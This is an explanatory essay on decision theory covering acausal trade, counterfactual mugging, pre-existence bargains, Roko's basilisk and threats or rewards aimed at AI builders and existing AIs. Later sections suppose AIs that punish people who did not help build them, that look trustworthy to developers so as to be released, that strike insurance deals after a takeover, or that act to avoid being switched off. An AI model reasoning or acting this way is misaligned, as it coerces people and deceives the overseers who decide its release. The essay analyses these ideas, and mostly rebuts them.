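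The connection must also be strong. Suppose that a parent's choice matches the child's with probability p, whichever way the child chooses, and keep the values of 10 for a happy life without children and 2 for a miserable life with them. Having children is then the better policy only if 2 × p is greater than 10 × (1 − p), so p must be above about 83%. A weaker connection would be enough if the sacrifice were smaller. If life with children were worth 9, p would only have to be above about 53%.

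What the person knows about her parents also matters. One commenter compared the case to voting. A voter's decision is evidence of how others will vote only to the extent that she doesn't already know, and she usually knows a good deal. The commenter wrote that "as you learn more, you control less". A woman who knows that her parents wanted a large family, or that they had her by accident, has little reason to think that her existence depended on her current reasoning.

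Another commenter described a planet where the connection might be strong enough. Conditions there stay almost the same for an enormous number of generations, and no messages pass from one generation to the next. Someone living there could reasonably suppose that her ancestors had been in her position and had the same thoughts.

A later commenter asked whether the argument could ever apply on Earth. Nobody has a reason to start acting on it, because it works only if earlier generations already acted on it. But if many generations accepted it by mistake, their descendants might have a reason to accept it too. Someone else had already seen this as a danger of spreading the argument, since future people would then have to take it into account.

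## Bargains with agents that might not have existed

Another argument starts from an imaginary meeting of all the agents that might have existed, held before any of them exists. They agree on how far those that come to exist will serve the others' aims. According to this proposal, agents that do exist should honour the agreement, even though they never actually made it.

Suppose a builder has 100 tonnes of steel and tosses a coin to decide which of two machines to make. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each machine's utility is the square root of the number of tonnes that go into its favourite product, whoever makes it. Without a deal, the machine that gets built uses all the steel for its own product and gets a utility of 10, while the other gets 0, so each has an expected utility of 5 before the toss. If they agreed that the winner would keep 64 tonnes and use 36 for the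 loser's product, each would get 8 if it won and 6 if it lost, for an average of 7. Both would accept. But once the builder has made the paperclip machine, honouring the deal reduces that machine's utility from 10 to 8, and the staple machine cannot object because it was never built.

Such a bargain would be an extreme form of acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that cannot affect one another but can each predict what the other would do. Usually both partners are assumed to exist, perhaps in distant parts of the universe. In this case, each knows that if it exists, the other does not.

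### Counterfactual mugging

Decision theorists usually discuss such bargains through a simpler case from Nesov's LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, the trustworthy predictor, tells a woman that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay on tails. She did not know about the deal before the toss, she will never meet Omega again, and paying will have no other effect.

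Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Paying is still the better policy if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as it is right more than 50.5% of the time and is equally reliable about people who would pay and people who would refuse.

Followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay because they know the coin landed tails, while a follower of UDT pays. Paying is harder to accept than leaving $1,000 in the transparent-box problem, where the woman who leaves it goes home with a million. Here she goes home $100 poorer, and she would have been compensated only if the coin had landed heads. If she had known about the game beforehand, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused, but in Nesov's story she has no chance to.

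One commenter offered a more familiar version. A company selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize comes to your house with the last two, one of which must win. You are out, so a neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Several readers thought you would owe him the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others pointed out that you will still be neighbours, and that he might have given you the prize even if you were someone who wouldn't cover a loss. Both points weaken the comparison, because they give you ordinary reasons to pay that the woman facing Omega lacks.

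Another commenter imagined No-mega, a being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If there is a chance p of meeting No-mega and otherwise a person meets Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%. Defenders of paying answered that the original problem includes Omega but not No-mega. That is a fair reply to someone changing the subject, but a person who judges her policy from before she met anyone has to consider every being that might have rewarded or penalised it. The defenders therefore also need to claim, as one of them did, that meeting Omega is much more likely than meeting Omega while No-mega is also watching.

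The case for paying is stronger in a symmetric version, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the woman $10,000 if she would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who would pay in both cases is certain to end up $9,900 richer, while someone who would refuse in both gets nothing. But there is no obvious way to make existence the stake in this version, because in one of the two outcomes there would be nobody for Omega to ask.

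### Armstrong's argument from profit

Armstrong (2017) argues in *Acausal trade*, a series of LessWrong posts, that pre-existence bargains resemble the bargains that favour FDT and UDT but lack what makes those attractive. He asks when an agent would benefit from changing its decision theory.

He starts with Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent would expect to end up richer by committing itself to one box before the predictor examined it. Suppose an agent recognises the correlations that FDT counts but still chooses by CDT's rule. It would notice that even an old prediction reflects how it reasons, so it would rewrite itself to take one box in every such problem, again expecting to end up richer.

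In the mugging, an agent that thinks about such gambles beforehand gains $4,950 on average by becoming one that pays, and Armstrong thinks any reasonable agent would make the change early. But if the agent first considers the matter when Omega announces tails, the change would cost $100 and bring in nothing. Armstrong thinks this agent has been lucky and has no reason to undo its luck.

He makes the same point with arithmetic. Suppose Omega's demand depends on whether 17 × 19 is 323 instead of on a coin flip. The agent could commit itself to paying before it works out the product, but it would do better to finish the multiplication first.

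An agent can prepare for most gambles by thinking early enough, but it can't prepare for its own creation. Armstrong imagines Omega telling someone that there was a 50% chance that a person with radically different values would have been born instead. He sees no profit in serving those values, because even at the first moment she could agree to do so, she would only lose by agreeing. "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late," he writes. A farmer who has already brought in a full harvest also gains nothing by insuring it against a summer drought, but he could have bought the insurance in spring.

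The coin that chose between the two machines shows the difference.

| Gamble | When the agent agrees | Effect of agreeing | Could it agree then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's coin | before the toss | gains $4,950 on average | yes |
| Omega's coin | after tails | loses $100 | yes |
| the builder's coin | before the toss | gains 2 on average | no |
| the builder's coin | after its creation | loses 2 | yes |

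Armstrong adds that even if there were some abstract reason for FDT agents to honour the deal, an agent that didn't honour it would never want to change its mind, because it would gain nothing by doing so. He concludes that neither people nor the agents they create have to honour such deals. But an agent built to judge its policies from before its creation would have no reason to change either, because honouring the deal is best by its own standard. So his argument shows that an existing agent that doesn't honour the deal wouldn't want to start, but it is less clear that an agent already disposed to honour it would be making a mistake.

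### Three exceptions

Armstrong allows that such a deal can become profitable in three situations. In one, the agent may be a simulation run by someone who is still deciding what to create. Two simulated machines could both gain from negotiating a deal, even though neither finished machine would. An agent that can't tell whether it is the simulation or the finished machine may therefore do well to agree, for the same reason that the woman who might be simulated might take one box in the Prometheus case.

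The second exception is a large network of agents that have committed themselves to the pre-existence deal and enforce it. If the paperclip machine would lose 2 by honouring the deal and the network would take away 3 for breaking it, the machine should honour it. This is an ordinary incentive about what happens after the machine is created. It doesn't explain why the network's first members joined, when there was nobody to penalise them for staying out. HonoreDB's argument about evolution had the same difficulty explaining how the process would start.

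Finally, worlds without the agent might be real. According to modal realism, every possible world exists just as ours does. If that is true, the builder's coin landed the other way in some world, and a staple machine exists there. The paperclip machine could make staples in its own world, expecting the staple machine to make paperclips in the other. Armstrong regards this as ordinary acausal trade, and he sees no philosophical distinction between another world and a part of our own universe that nothing here can affect.

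Caspar Oesterheld, who has studied this kind of cooperation, argues that if we probably live in a very large universe or multiverse, and some of its inhabitants reason as we do, then taking their values into account makes it more likely that they do the same for us. To get the full benefit, he thinks, the collaborators should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. Agents in a pre-existence deal would also maximise a shared sum. But Oesterheld's collaborators are all assumed to exist, so one who cares about distant places gains from what actually happens there.

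### Waiting to exist

The introduction to *Acausal trade* assumes that an agent owes nothing to the values it might have had. Another instalment of *Acausal trade*, on decision algorithms, compares the rules that agents might follow with and without this assumption. Agents A and B have utilities u_A and u_B, and they exist with probabilities p_A and p_B.

Armstrong first imagines "waiting souls", disembodied representatives who negotiate before the universe begins. They could give everyone's utility equal weight, but then an agent with a one-in-a-billion chance of existing would count as much as one that was almost certain to exist, and its influence would suddenly vanish if its chance fell to zero. It is more sensible to weight each agent by its probability and maximise

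p_A × u_A + p_B × u_B.

Whichever agent exists works toward both agents' goals, even if the other never exists. Under this rule, the two machines in the steel example would split the 100 tonnes equally, and each could expect a utility of about 7.07 before the toss.

"Existing souls" instead count an agent's utility only in worlds where that agent exists. If A exists, it discounts any benefit to B by the chance that B exists too. When that chance is 30%, A will give up at most 0.3 of a unit of its own utility to provide B with one unit. When the two can't both exist, A gives up nothing, so the paperclip machine would keep all the steel.

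The second rule has a side effect that Armstrong calls a double decrease. When fewer agents exist, fewer can contribute, and each contributes less because its help is less likely to reach anyone. If half as many agents exist and each gives half as much, the total falls to a quarter. Waiting souls avoid this because they help agents whether or not those agents exist. Armstrong also describes agents that first look at who else is in the network and join only if they would gain. Such agents turn down some trades that existing souls would make, so the network shrinks further.

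The rule for existing souls would not suit a paperclip maximiser, which also cares about worlds where it does not exist. But the rule for waiting souls is hard to follow, because the negotiators have to agree on how probable every possible agent is, and each has to spend effort ruling out partners whose existence is logically impossible. They also have to weigh opposite aims against each other. If a machine that wanted as few paperclips as possible had been just as likely to exist as the maximiser, and cared as much about each paperclip, their weights would cancel, and neither would get any help with paperclips.

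### How far back to go

A follower of UDT can reject Armstrong's test, which measures profit from the moment the agent first exists. Under UDT, the woman should set aside the news that the coin landed tails and pay Omega, although she gets nothing for it. If the machine's existence is one more observation, it should be set aside too, and a policy worth 7 is better than one worth 5. Someone who already accepts paying after tails for no profit won't be troubled that a deal brings no profit after creation.

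Armstrong's position also has an odd consequence. Suppose two women have the same values and both learn that the coin landed tails. One thought about such gambles yesterday and resolved to pay, and the other has never considered them. On his account, the first was right to become someone who pays, while the second should keep her $100. This is less strange if the resolution resembles a promise, since promises often create obligations. But a defender of UDT thinks the difference shouldn't matter, because Omega's forecast depends on what each woman would do, however she came to be that way.

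A more serious difficulty for UDT is deciding which standpoint counts as "before". In the steel example, the machine's best policy depends on the answer. After its creation, the paperclip machine does best by keeping all 100 tonnes. From just before the toss, it does best by sharing the steel equally with one rival. But suppose the builder had first picked the two designs at random from 100, each for a machine that wanted a different product. Before that choice, each machine had one chance in 100 of existing, so its expected utility without a deal was 0.1. If every machine agreed to divide the steel equally among all 100 products, each machine's expected utility would be 1. The paperclip machine should therefore use 99 tonnes for products it doesn't want, which reduces its utility from 10 to 1.

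An agent that reasons from an earlier standpoint will often have to consider more possible agents, and therefore more claims on what it has. An agent that reasoned from the earliest possible standpoint would also set aside its knowledge of arithmetic, so it could not work out which policy was best.

In a more recent online discussion of deals between civilisations, one participant suggested that a trading partner might take into account all the physical facts about a civilisation's history up to some point, but leave open certain logical facts that determine whether such a history ends in success. This would be like knowing everything about a bet on a digit of pi except the digit. The participant thought the facts left open should not depend on core parts of the agent's own reasoning. That restriction makes sense, because an agent can suppose that a coin fell differently and go on reasoning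 as before, but it can't easily suppose that it was a much worse reasoner and then plan on that basis.

The restriction might allow the paperclip machine to treat the result of the builder's coin toss as open, since the toss did not depend on how the machine reasons. But the restriction would not determine whether the machine should also treat the choice of designs as open. Nobody seems to have a principled way to settle this, and the machine has to settle it before it can know what the deal requires.

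### The case for trading with agents that never exist

In a discussion of whether humanity could insure itself against losing control of its AI, the same participant argued that trading with non-existent agents is normal. Under such a deal, in worlds where humanity lost control, the AI that took over would leave a trillionth of its resources to humanity. In worlds where humanity succeeded, the friendly AI it built would spend a millionth of its resources on the other AI's goals. Only one of the two AIs exists in any one world, so whichever exists gives up resources for a benefit in a world where it doesn't exist.

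If humanity has a 15% chance of success and both AIs would control equal resources, the AI that takes over expects to receive about 176,000 times as much from the bargain as it gives. The participant thought agents would often accept such offers. People who badly want insurance will pay a lot for it, and an agent that will also trade with partners who turn out not to exist has more offers to choose from. It will sometimes spend resources in a world where its partner never appears, so the partner must offer enough to cover that risk, as Omega does with its $10,000.

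Some agents would still be more cautious, because someone who wants insurance is trying to avoid bad outcomes and may prefer a partner who is sure to exist over a generous one who might not. Another participant doubted that distant partners could work out whom to pay. If a civilisation died out, they would have to guess which of many plausible civilisations it was, and each extra binary digit of uncertainty doubles the number of candidates. With 20 digits there are more than a million, so a payment spread evenly would give each less than a millionth of the total. This is a strong objection to insuring one particular civilisation, but a weaker one to a deal with whichever agents fit a broad description.

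Calling the bargain "normal" also assumes a lot. Insurers often collect premiums from people whose houses never burn down, but both parties exist when they sign the contract. In the AI case, the gains are averages over possible worlds, assessed before anyone knows which AI exists. An agent that cares only about its own world, and knows that its partner isn't in it, still has no reason to keep its side of the bargain.

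An agent that refuses to deal with partners it knows don't exist may still help them indirectly. Suppose the paperclip machine knows that the staple machine lost the coin toss, but a distant third machine, which wants glass, doesn't know the result. The glass machine might promise to make paperclips where it is if the paperclip machine makes staples here, hoping that the staple machine would have made glass in return if it had existed. The paperclip machine has an ordinary reason to agree, because it gains paperclips from a partner that might well exist, even though the staples are for one that doesn't. This arrangement is therefore closer to Armstrong's network than to a deal made before existence.

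### Creating Bob the Jerk

In the trades so far, agents promoted one another's aims. In Creating Bob the Jerk, a problem LessWrong readers discussed in 2012, two agents offer each other existence. Omega gives a woman named Alice a machine that can create a man named Bob, whose company would make her life worse. In some other possible worlds, Bob exists, Alice doesn't, and Bob has a machine that could create her. He would use it if and only if she would create him. The problem is whether Alice should create Bob.

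Suppose each day of Alice's life is worth Y to her without Bob and Y − X with him, and never existing is worth 0. If there are as many worlds of Bob's kind as of hers, refusing to create him gives her Y a day in half of the worlds and 0 in the other half, for an average of Y/2. Creating him gives her Y − X a day in all of them. Judged from before either exists, the deal is better for her if Y is greater than 2X, meaning that Bob's existence takes away less than half the value of each day. Her lifespan doesn't matter if it is the same in every world.

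The answer changes if her worlds outnumber Bob's. With m of her worlds for each of his, creating him is worth (m + 1)(Y − X) in total and refusing is worth mY, so creating him is better when X is less than Y/(m + 1).

| Alice's worlds for each of Bob's | Creating Bob is better if X is below | With Y at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y/2 | 50 |
| 10 | Y/11 | about 9.1 |
| 1,000 | Y/1001 | about 0.1 |

These limits hold only if never existing has a value of 0. If its value is n instead, the limit becomes (Y − n)/(m + 1). With equal numbers of worlds (m = 1), Y = 100 and n = 60, Alice should accept Bob only if he costs her less than 20 a day.

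Several readers thought Bob's worlds must be far rarer than Alice's. Bob is by definition someone who would create Alice specifically, so a full description of him includes a description of her and much more. On one common way of assigning probabilities to possible things, each extra binary digit in a description halves the probability. Ten extra digits would make Alice's worlds about 1,000 times as common as Bob's, so the bargain would be worthwhile for her only if sharing a world with him were almost as good as having it to herself. For the same reason, she would not have to create everyone who might have created her.

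The argument is weaker if Bob, too, was given a machine that can make Alice, because he then doesn't need to carry her description in his head. One reader added that Alice's options depend on how narrowly she defines Bob. If she means one exact person, she is just as specific, and the two may be about equally probable. If she means anyone who would offer the same bargain, there are many more Bobs, but also many more people she might have to create.

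Another reader thought the bargain made no sense, because Alice creates Bob and he can't exist in a world without her. The reply was that if Alice can think about Bob in some detail, a more complete version of him presumably exists in some possible world. This shows at most that Bob is possible, but the bargain also requires him to predict what Alice would do in a world where she has never lived.

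One commenter simplified the case by going back to Prometheus. He draws up plans for two people, tosses a coin, and creates Alice. He then tells her that if the coin had landed the other way, he would have created her only if he expected her to give him $100 in the present case. Bob plays no part in this version, which is counterfactual mugging with existence as the prize. If V is the dollar value of Alice's life and never existing is worth 0, a policy of paying is worth V − $50 on average and a policy of refusing is worth half of V, so paying is better when V is above $100. Armstrong's objection still applies, because Alice could not have agreed to anything before the toss.

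If the worlds in which Bob exists are real, Alice may have an incentive to create him. But, as with Prometheus's simulations, it would be an incentive to bring someone else into existence, in this case a second Alice in a world the first Alice will never see.

The calculation also leaves out other agents who might create Alice. One reader proposed an Anti-Bob, who would create Alice if and only if she did not create Bob. Suppose he is just as unpleasant as Bob, and that his worlds, Bob's and Alice's are equally numerous. If Alice creates Bob, she gets Y − X in her own worlds and in Bob's. If she refuses, she gets Y in her own worlds and Y − X in Anti-Bob's, so refusing is better however small X is. Refusing is better still if an Anti-Bob would create and torture her if she created Bob.

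The reader who invented Anti-Bob thought him even less probable than Bob, so he would weaken the original bargain without cancelling it. If there were nine Anti-Bob worlds for every ten Bob worlds and ten Alice worlds, creating Bob would be better only if X were below Y/11, instead of Y/2. Alice would have to estimate the difference between two numbers she has almost no way to estimate, and someone could then propose another being that changes the balance again.

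## Threats and rewards aimed at those who could build an AI

Bob could offer Alice existence in return for his own. People who might build an AI already exist, so a future AI has to offer them something else. It might seem able to promise wealth to everyone who helped build it, or punishment to everyone who could have helped and didn't. If people believed this, more of them would help, and the AI would be more likely to exist. It would then seem to have brought itself into existence through a promise it keeps only afterwards.

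### Roko's argument

The best-known version of this idea is a threat that a LessWrong contributor using the name Roko described in a post on 23 July 2010. The post was about an AI designed to do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Such an AI would save many lives, so it would want to be built as early as possible. Roko suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about the risk of human extinction but did not give all their disposable income to reducing it, because people who foresaw the punishment would give more. In a passage quoted in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Roko wrote that the future might be pleasant for people who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it.

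Roko offered this as a reason not to build such an AI. Most of the LessWrong readers who replied rejected the argument. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made the argument far better known. People call it "Roko's basilisk", after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument is supposed to expose a person to the threat.

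The incentive is aimed at people and is meant to get them to help build the AI, which is its supposed source. Each person already exists and can compare giving money with keeping it, so if the threat were believable, it would be an ordinary incentive for them. Nobody is being given an incentive to exist. The AI also has to decide whether to punish people, but that decision comes after they have built it.

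### Whether the AI would carry out the threat

By the time the AI can punish anyone, it already exists, which is all the threat was meant to achieve. Punishing people would use up resources and could not make its creation any earlier or more likely. An AI that followed CDT or EDT would therefore not carry out the threat.

The AI is in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker after he reaches the city, and its builders are in the position of the driver. Unlike the hitchhiker, however, the AI did not yet exist when its builders decided whether to help it, and the same is true of the people Prometheus created.

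*Roko's Basilisk*, a wiki page shared by the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, has stated this objection in two ways. In an earlier version, the AI "can't affect the probability of its existence" once it exists, so torturing people for their past decisions would waste resources. In a later version, the AI will "by default" see such torture as a waste, because it doesn't causally further the AI's plans. Rob Bensinger appears to have made the change on 12 August 2022.

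The earlier wording assumed something that decision theorists dispute. Followers of FDT would take into account people's forecasts of the AI, which may have influenced whether they built it. The word "causally" limits the objection to effects that every theory recognises, and "by default" allows for an AI that reasons differently. The concession is narrow, because both versions accept that some decision procedures could carry out such a threat but deny that this is enough to make the threat work.

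### A larger share of possible worlds

Defenders of the threat reply that the AI should consider its policy as a whole. The AI Alignment Forum page describes an earlier agent who knows exactly how a later agent's program works. The program does things she likes if she left it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Because she knows this, the threat can influence her before anyone runs the program. In a later online discussion, one participant said that if people and the AI both work through the same argument, the AI's conclusion may help determine the share of possible worlds in which people build it.

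Suppose there is a 40% chance that people will build the AI if they expect no punishment for not helping, and a 50% chance if they expect punishment. The AI would have 100 units of resources to use for its goals, and punishing everyone who didn't help would take 1 unit. It assigns a value of 0 to never existing. If people always correctly predict whether it will punish, then before it exists, a policy of punishing has an expected value of 0.50 × 99 = 49.5, compared with 0.40 × 100 = 40 for a policy of not punishing. Once it exists, punishing leaves it with 99 units instead of 100.

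As with the machine that could repay its builder, the better policy depends on whether the AI sets aside its knowledge that it exists. Another participant in the discussion thought that an AI might have good reason to rewrite itself to honour such deals, but only those that began after the rewriting. This is close to Armstrong's view that it is always too late to insure against never existing.

Even from the earlier standpoint, punishing can easily become the worse policy. With these chances, it is better only if the AI loses less than 20 units by punishing. An AI that cared only about paperclips might lose little by punishing people, but Roko's AI was supposed to care about humanity, so it would also have to count the suffering it caused. And if people would otherwise have built another AI with the same goals, this one would value never existing at about 100 and would gain nothing by punishing.

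A threat might also make people less willing to build the AI. One of Roko's readers said that threats of torture would bring the developers an angry mob instead of donations, and Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. If he had expected some design to torture people who hadn't helped it, Yudkowsky said, "I would just build a different AI instead". If the expectation of punishment reduced the chance of creation from 40% to 30%, a policy of punishing would be worth only 29.7. The better people could foresee the AI's conduct, the more reason it would have to be harmless.

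Someone might help anyway because he feared that other people would build the punishing AI without him. As one commenter pointed out, this needs no unusual decision theory. He would know that its builders were designing it to punish people who hadn't helped, and he would join them to be safe. The threat would then come from the builders, much as it might from a gang that recruits by intimidation. The commenter saw no strong reason to think that anyone would build such a machine.

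### What people can know about the AI

The argument so far assumes that people can correctly forecast whether the AI would punish them. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty of doing so is one of the main obstacles to making such a threat work. The AI would do best if people expected punishment and it then didn't punish them. To prevent this, people would need to understand its reasoning well enough to tell an AI that would punish them from one that only seemed likely to. In 2014 he doubted that anyone on Earth knew enough to do this, even if they were trying to make themselves vulnerable to the threat.

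The table keeps the figures of 40% and 50% and varies how often people forecast the AI's conduct correctly.

| Forecasts that are correct | Chance of creation if it would punish | Chance of creation if it would not | Value of punishing | Value of not punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 40% | 49.5 | 40 |
| 60% | 46% | 44% | 45.5 | 44 |
| 50% | 45% | 45% | 44.6 | 45 |

In the bottom row, half the people expect punishment whatever the AI is really like. Their fear makes the AI more likely to be created whether or not it punishes anyone, so punishing people uses 1% of its resources and gains it nothing.

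A participant who was worried about the threat suggested that a rough idea of the AI might be enough. The table gives this some support, because punishing becomes the better policy once a little over 52% of forecasts are correct. People's forecasts would therefore have to be almost worthless, not just poor, to justify dismissing the threat on that basis.

There is good reason to think that people's fear of being punished by a future AI doesn't depend on what the AI would actually do. A person who read Roko's post in 2010 and believed it would have believed it just as firmly even if every AI built later were harmless, because the belief came from the post and not from any AI. Other participants argued that a superintelligent AI could look back and see that the people who feared it had done no mathematics and examined no program that could have told them what it would do. Even an honest estimate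 of a 1% chance of punishment gives the AI a reason to punish only if the person would have given a lower estimate for an AI that wasn't going to punish anyone.

The threat also has to change what people do. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* doubted that human psychology could process such a threat, and thought that nobody had changed their contribution to AI because of it. If the expectation of punishment increased the chance of creation only from 40% to 40.1%, punishing would be worthwhile, even with perfect forecasts, only if the AI lost less than about a quarter of a unit by doing it.

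### Refusing to give in

A common answer is that people should ignore such threats. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can predict her victims and sends a letter demanding $1,000 only to someone she expects to pay. An agent who follows functional decision theory would refuse if she received the letter. She would reason that if she were someone who paid, she would lose $1,000, but if she were someone who refused, she would never have received the letter. The blackmailer predicts that this agent would refuse, so she doesn't send her the letter.

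People who worry about Roko's argument sometimes fear that they should have resolved to refuse before they heard it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a relevant case called retro-blackmail. A researcher with a damaging computer virus studies an AI's original source code to decide whether the AI would give in to his demands. Even if the AI rewrites itself only later so that it always refuses, the researcher can work out from the original code that it would do this, so he doesn't release the virus. The outcome depends on how the agent eventually responds, so someone who first hears the argument today and decides to ignore it has lost nothing by not deciding sooner.

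In both of these cases, the blackmailer considers one victim at a time and gains nothing by threatening someone who would refuse. Roko's AI is supposed to threaten everyone who knows about the argument. If a few people gave in and their help mattered, a policy of punishing everyone else might still have made the AI more likely to exist. The AI could exempt people who would have refused whatever it did, since punishing them wouldn't change what they did. But if people foresaw the exemption, they would all have a reason to become refusers, so an AI that chose its policy as if it did not yet exist might not grant it. The threat is clearly pointless if everyone refuses. One person's refusal does less, but it still adds to the general expectation that such threats fail.

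Nobody has proved that agents who follow FDT or UDT would never give in to a threat, or defined exactly what separates a threat from an offer. Yudkowsky's informal rule is to accept trades that benefit both sides and ignore blackmail. He has also suggested a way to resist demands that are merely unfair. Two people have $10 to divide, and one threatens to leave both with nothing unless he gets $6. Yudkowsky thinks $5 would be fair, so he would accept the demand with a probability slightly below five sixths. The person making the threat then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5. According to the AI Alignment Forum page, Yudkowsky was writing about races to make the first commitment, not about Roko. But the method could also be used against a future AI if the AI knew how people would respond before it settled on its demand.

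### Threats from rival AIs

A person who wanted to obey would also have to know which AI to obey. People could build many AIs, and helping one makes the others less likely. If AI A would punish everyone who didn't help it, AI B might punish everyone who did. A commenter in *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* compared this to the usual objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God in case he exists. The objection is that there are too many possible gods and no way to tell which one to bet on.

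The participant who was worried about the threat answered that the possible AIs are not equally likely. An AI that punishes people for not helping it is a simple idea that many people have heard of, while an AI that punishes people for giving in to a different AI is more complicated. On this view, the threats only partly cancel.

The size of the remainder could matter. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 2% chance that A will exist and punish her if she doesn't help it, and a 1.9% chance that B will exist and punish her if she does. She would give up $1,000,000 to avoid either punishment. Refusing to help A then costs her $20,000 on average, and helping costs her $19,000 plus her contribution, so she should help if her contribution would be less than $1,000. But if she has the two probabilities reversed, helping costs her $1,000 more than refusing, plus her contribution. She would need to estimate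 both probabilities to within a tenth of a percentage point, even though nobody has designed either machine.

It is also doubtful that the more famous threat is the more likely one. An opponent in the same discussion replied that what people have heard of has very little to do with which AI they end up building. He also objected to giving in, because an AI that sees people yield to its rivals has more reason to make threats of its own.

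In *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, the first contributor tried to make the argument work without any bargain between people and a future AI. He imagined asking himself whether he should do everything he could to create an observer who would ask the same question and suffer horribly if it answered no. If other people had already answered yes, they might have filled the universe with simulated observers of this kind, and he might be one of them. He supposed that one person in 10,000 would ever ask the question if the world is what it appears to be, and that practically everyone would if it is simulated. Asking it would therefore multiply the odds that he was in the simulated world by about 10,000.

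A factor of 10,000 isn't much if the starting probability is tiny. If he had given the simulated world one chance in a billion, he should now give it about one in 100,000. The same factor would favour a universe full of observers who will suffer if they answer yes, so he faces the problem of rival threats again. He later doubted the calculation because exactly one observer is him in either world, so finding himself asking the question might not be evidence for either world. Even if the argument succeeded, the incentive would be to bring other observers into existence, as with Prometheus's simulations.

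### Hoping that an AI will repay its makers

The commenter who doubted that Roko's threat could motivate anyone had separately met two people who hoped that a future AI would reward them for projects that made its creation more likely. The same objection applies to their hope. Once the AI exists, their help is in the past, and rewarding it would take resources that the AI could use for its own goals.

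Unlike a threat, a promise gives people no reason to stop the project or to adopt a policy of refusing it. Its drawback is that the AI has to reward everyone who accepts, whereas a threat that everyone obeys leaves nobody to punish. Suppose the AI would owe its helpers 10 of its 100 units, and the promise would raise its chance of existing from 40% to 50%. With perfect forecasts, a policy of rewarding helpers has an expected value of 45 units before the AI exists, compared with 40 for a policy of keeping everything. Once the AI exists, it has 90 units if it rewards them and 100 if it doesn't.

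One commenter argued that the AI would pay. On this argument, people would help if they had good reason to expect payment, so the AI benefits if they have one, and they can have one only if the AI really does pay. The conclusion doesn't follow. A borrower would benefit if lenders could see that he was honest, but this doesn't make him honest. Similarly, the AI would benefit if people could tell that it was going to pay, but they may not be able to tell, and in that case paying gains it nothing.

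A critic of such hopes described what could go wrong when developers have to judge an AI from the outside. In the example, developers study a paperclip maximiser that they can still decide not to release, and conclude that there is a 50% chance it will give humanity half the universe. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which may be more than they would expect from the next AI that somebody builds, so they release it. But they would have formed the same impression of an AI that intended to give them nothing, and would have released that one too. It would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that gave humanity half the universe. The developers' decision therefore gives the AI a reason only to look trustworthy.

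Competition weakens the developers' bargaining position. If another team is close behind with a similar AI, that AI could offer its own developers a smaller share and still get released. The critic also pointed out that developers who could verify that an AI would keep a complicated bargain in the distant future would understand it well enough to build one that simply did what they wanted, so they would not need the bargain. HonoreDB's "hack" for making an AI obey its creators had the same problem.

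An AI can repay its funders in some ordinary ways. A woman who buys shares in a company that builds a profitable AI can expect dividends, because courts will enforce her rights as an owner. Developers could also design an AI to reward the people who funded it, just as they would design any other tool for a purpose. In both cases, the incentive to invest comes from the company, the courts or the developers, all of which already exist when the investor pays.

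Developers may eventually be able to build AI systems whose promises people can check. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that its maker will keep it, and predicts incentives to build systems that can make credible commitments, because these help people and machines cooperate. It also warns that the ability is "dual-use". An AI that could prove it would repay its friends could probably prove in the same way that it would punish its enemies. But it could not prove either before it existed, so any proof that its builders relied on would have to come from the people who designed it.

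An AI might also repay its makers out of gratitude. If it valued repaying people who had helped it, as many humans do, it would need no further incentive. Repayment would be one of its goals, so the objection that repayment wastes resources would not apply. Whether it had that goal would depend on how its developers had trained it, so the two people who hoped for a reward would be relying on the developers' success. A developer who could make an AI grateful might prefer to make it kind to everyone, including people who had never heard of it.

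## Avoiding destruction and other aims of an AI that already exists

An AI that already exists can also be the target of threats and rewards. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested on SL4, an online discussion list about advanced AI, that people could deter a hostile AI by promising to punish it. In his example, researchers in 2040 accidentally release an AI whose only goal is to calculate a certain number to 400 decimal places. It is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do so, and nobody in that world can stop it.

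But the researchers might have built a friendly AI instead. Nelson would promise in advance that, if they did, he would have the friendly AI create a copy of the hostile one and place it in a simulated 2040. He would let the copy finish its calculation if it spared humanity, but switch it off before it finished if it tried to destroy humanity. The real hostile AI would have read this promise and could not be sure that it wasn't the copy, so it might decide to spare humanity.

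This is a threat against an AI, unlike the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to gain dominance through AI.

### An objection and a reply

One might object that an AI doesn't choose to exist. The following exchange is a reconstruction, because people usually make the two arguments separately.

The objector says that punishing burglars discourages burglary because people can decide not to burgle. A hostile AI can't decide not to have been built, so promising to punish hostile AIs can't give any of them a reason not to come into existence.

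The reply is that the promise can work without giving an AI an incentive to bring itself into existence. Once an AI exists, it has aims, and its choices affect how well it achieves them. It may want to avoid destruction, stop anyone from changing its goals, or gain money and computers. Anyone who can affect these things can reward or punish it. The AI can still choose whether to attack anyone, even though it didn't choose to be hostile.

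Nelson's AI cares only about calculating a number, and it can't finish if someone switches it off. It therefore has a reason to avoid destruction, and a threat of destruction could change what it does. The reply doesn't depend on the AI fearing death or enjoying being alive.

The objector is right about creation, and the reply is consistent with this. It shows that threats and rewards can influence what an existing AI does and whether it survives. They can influence which AIs come into existence only through the people who build them, as with the threats against builders.

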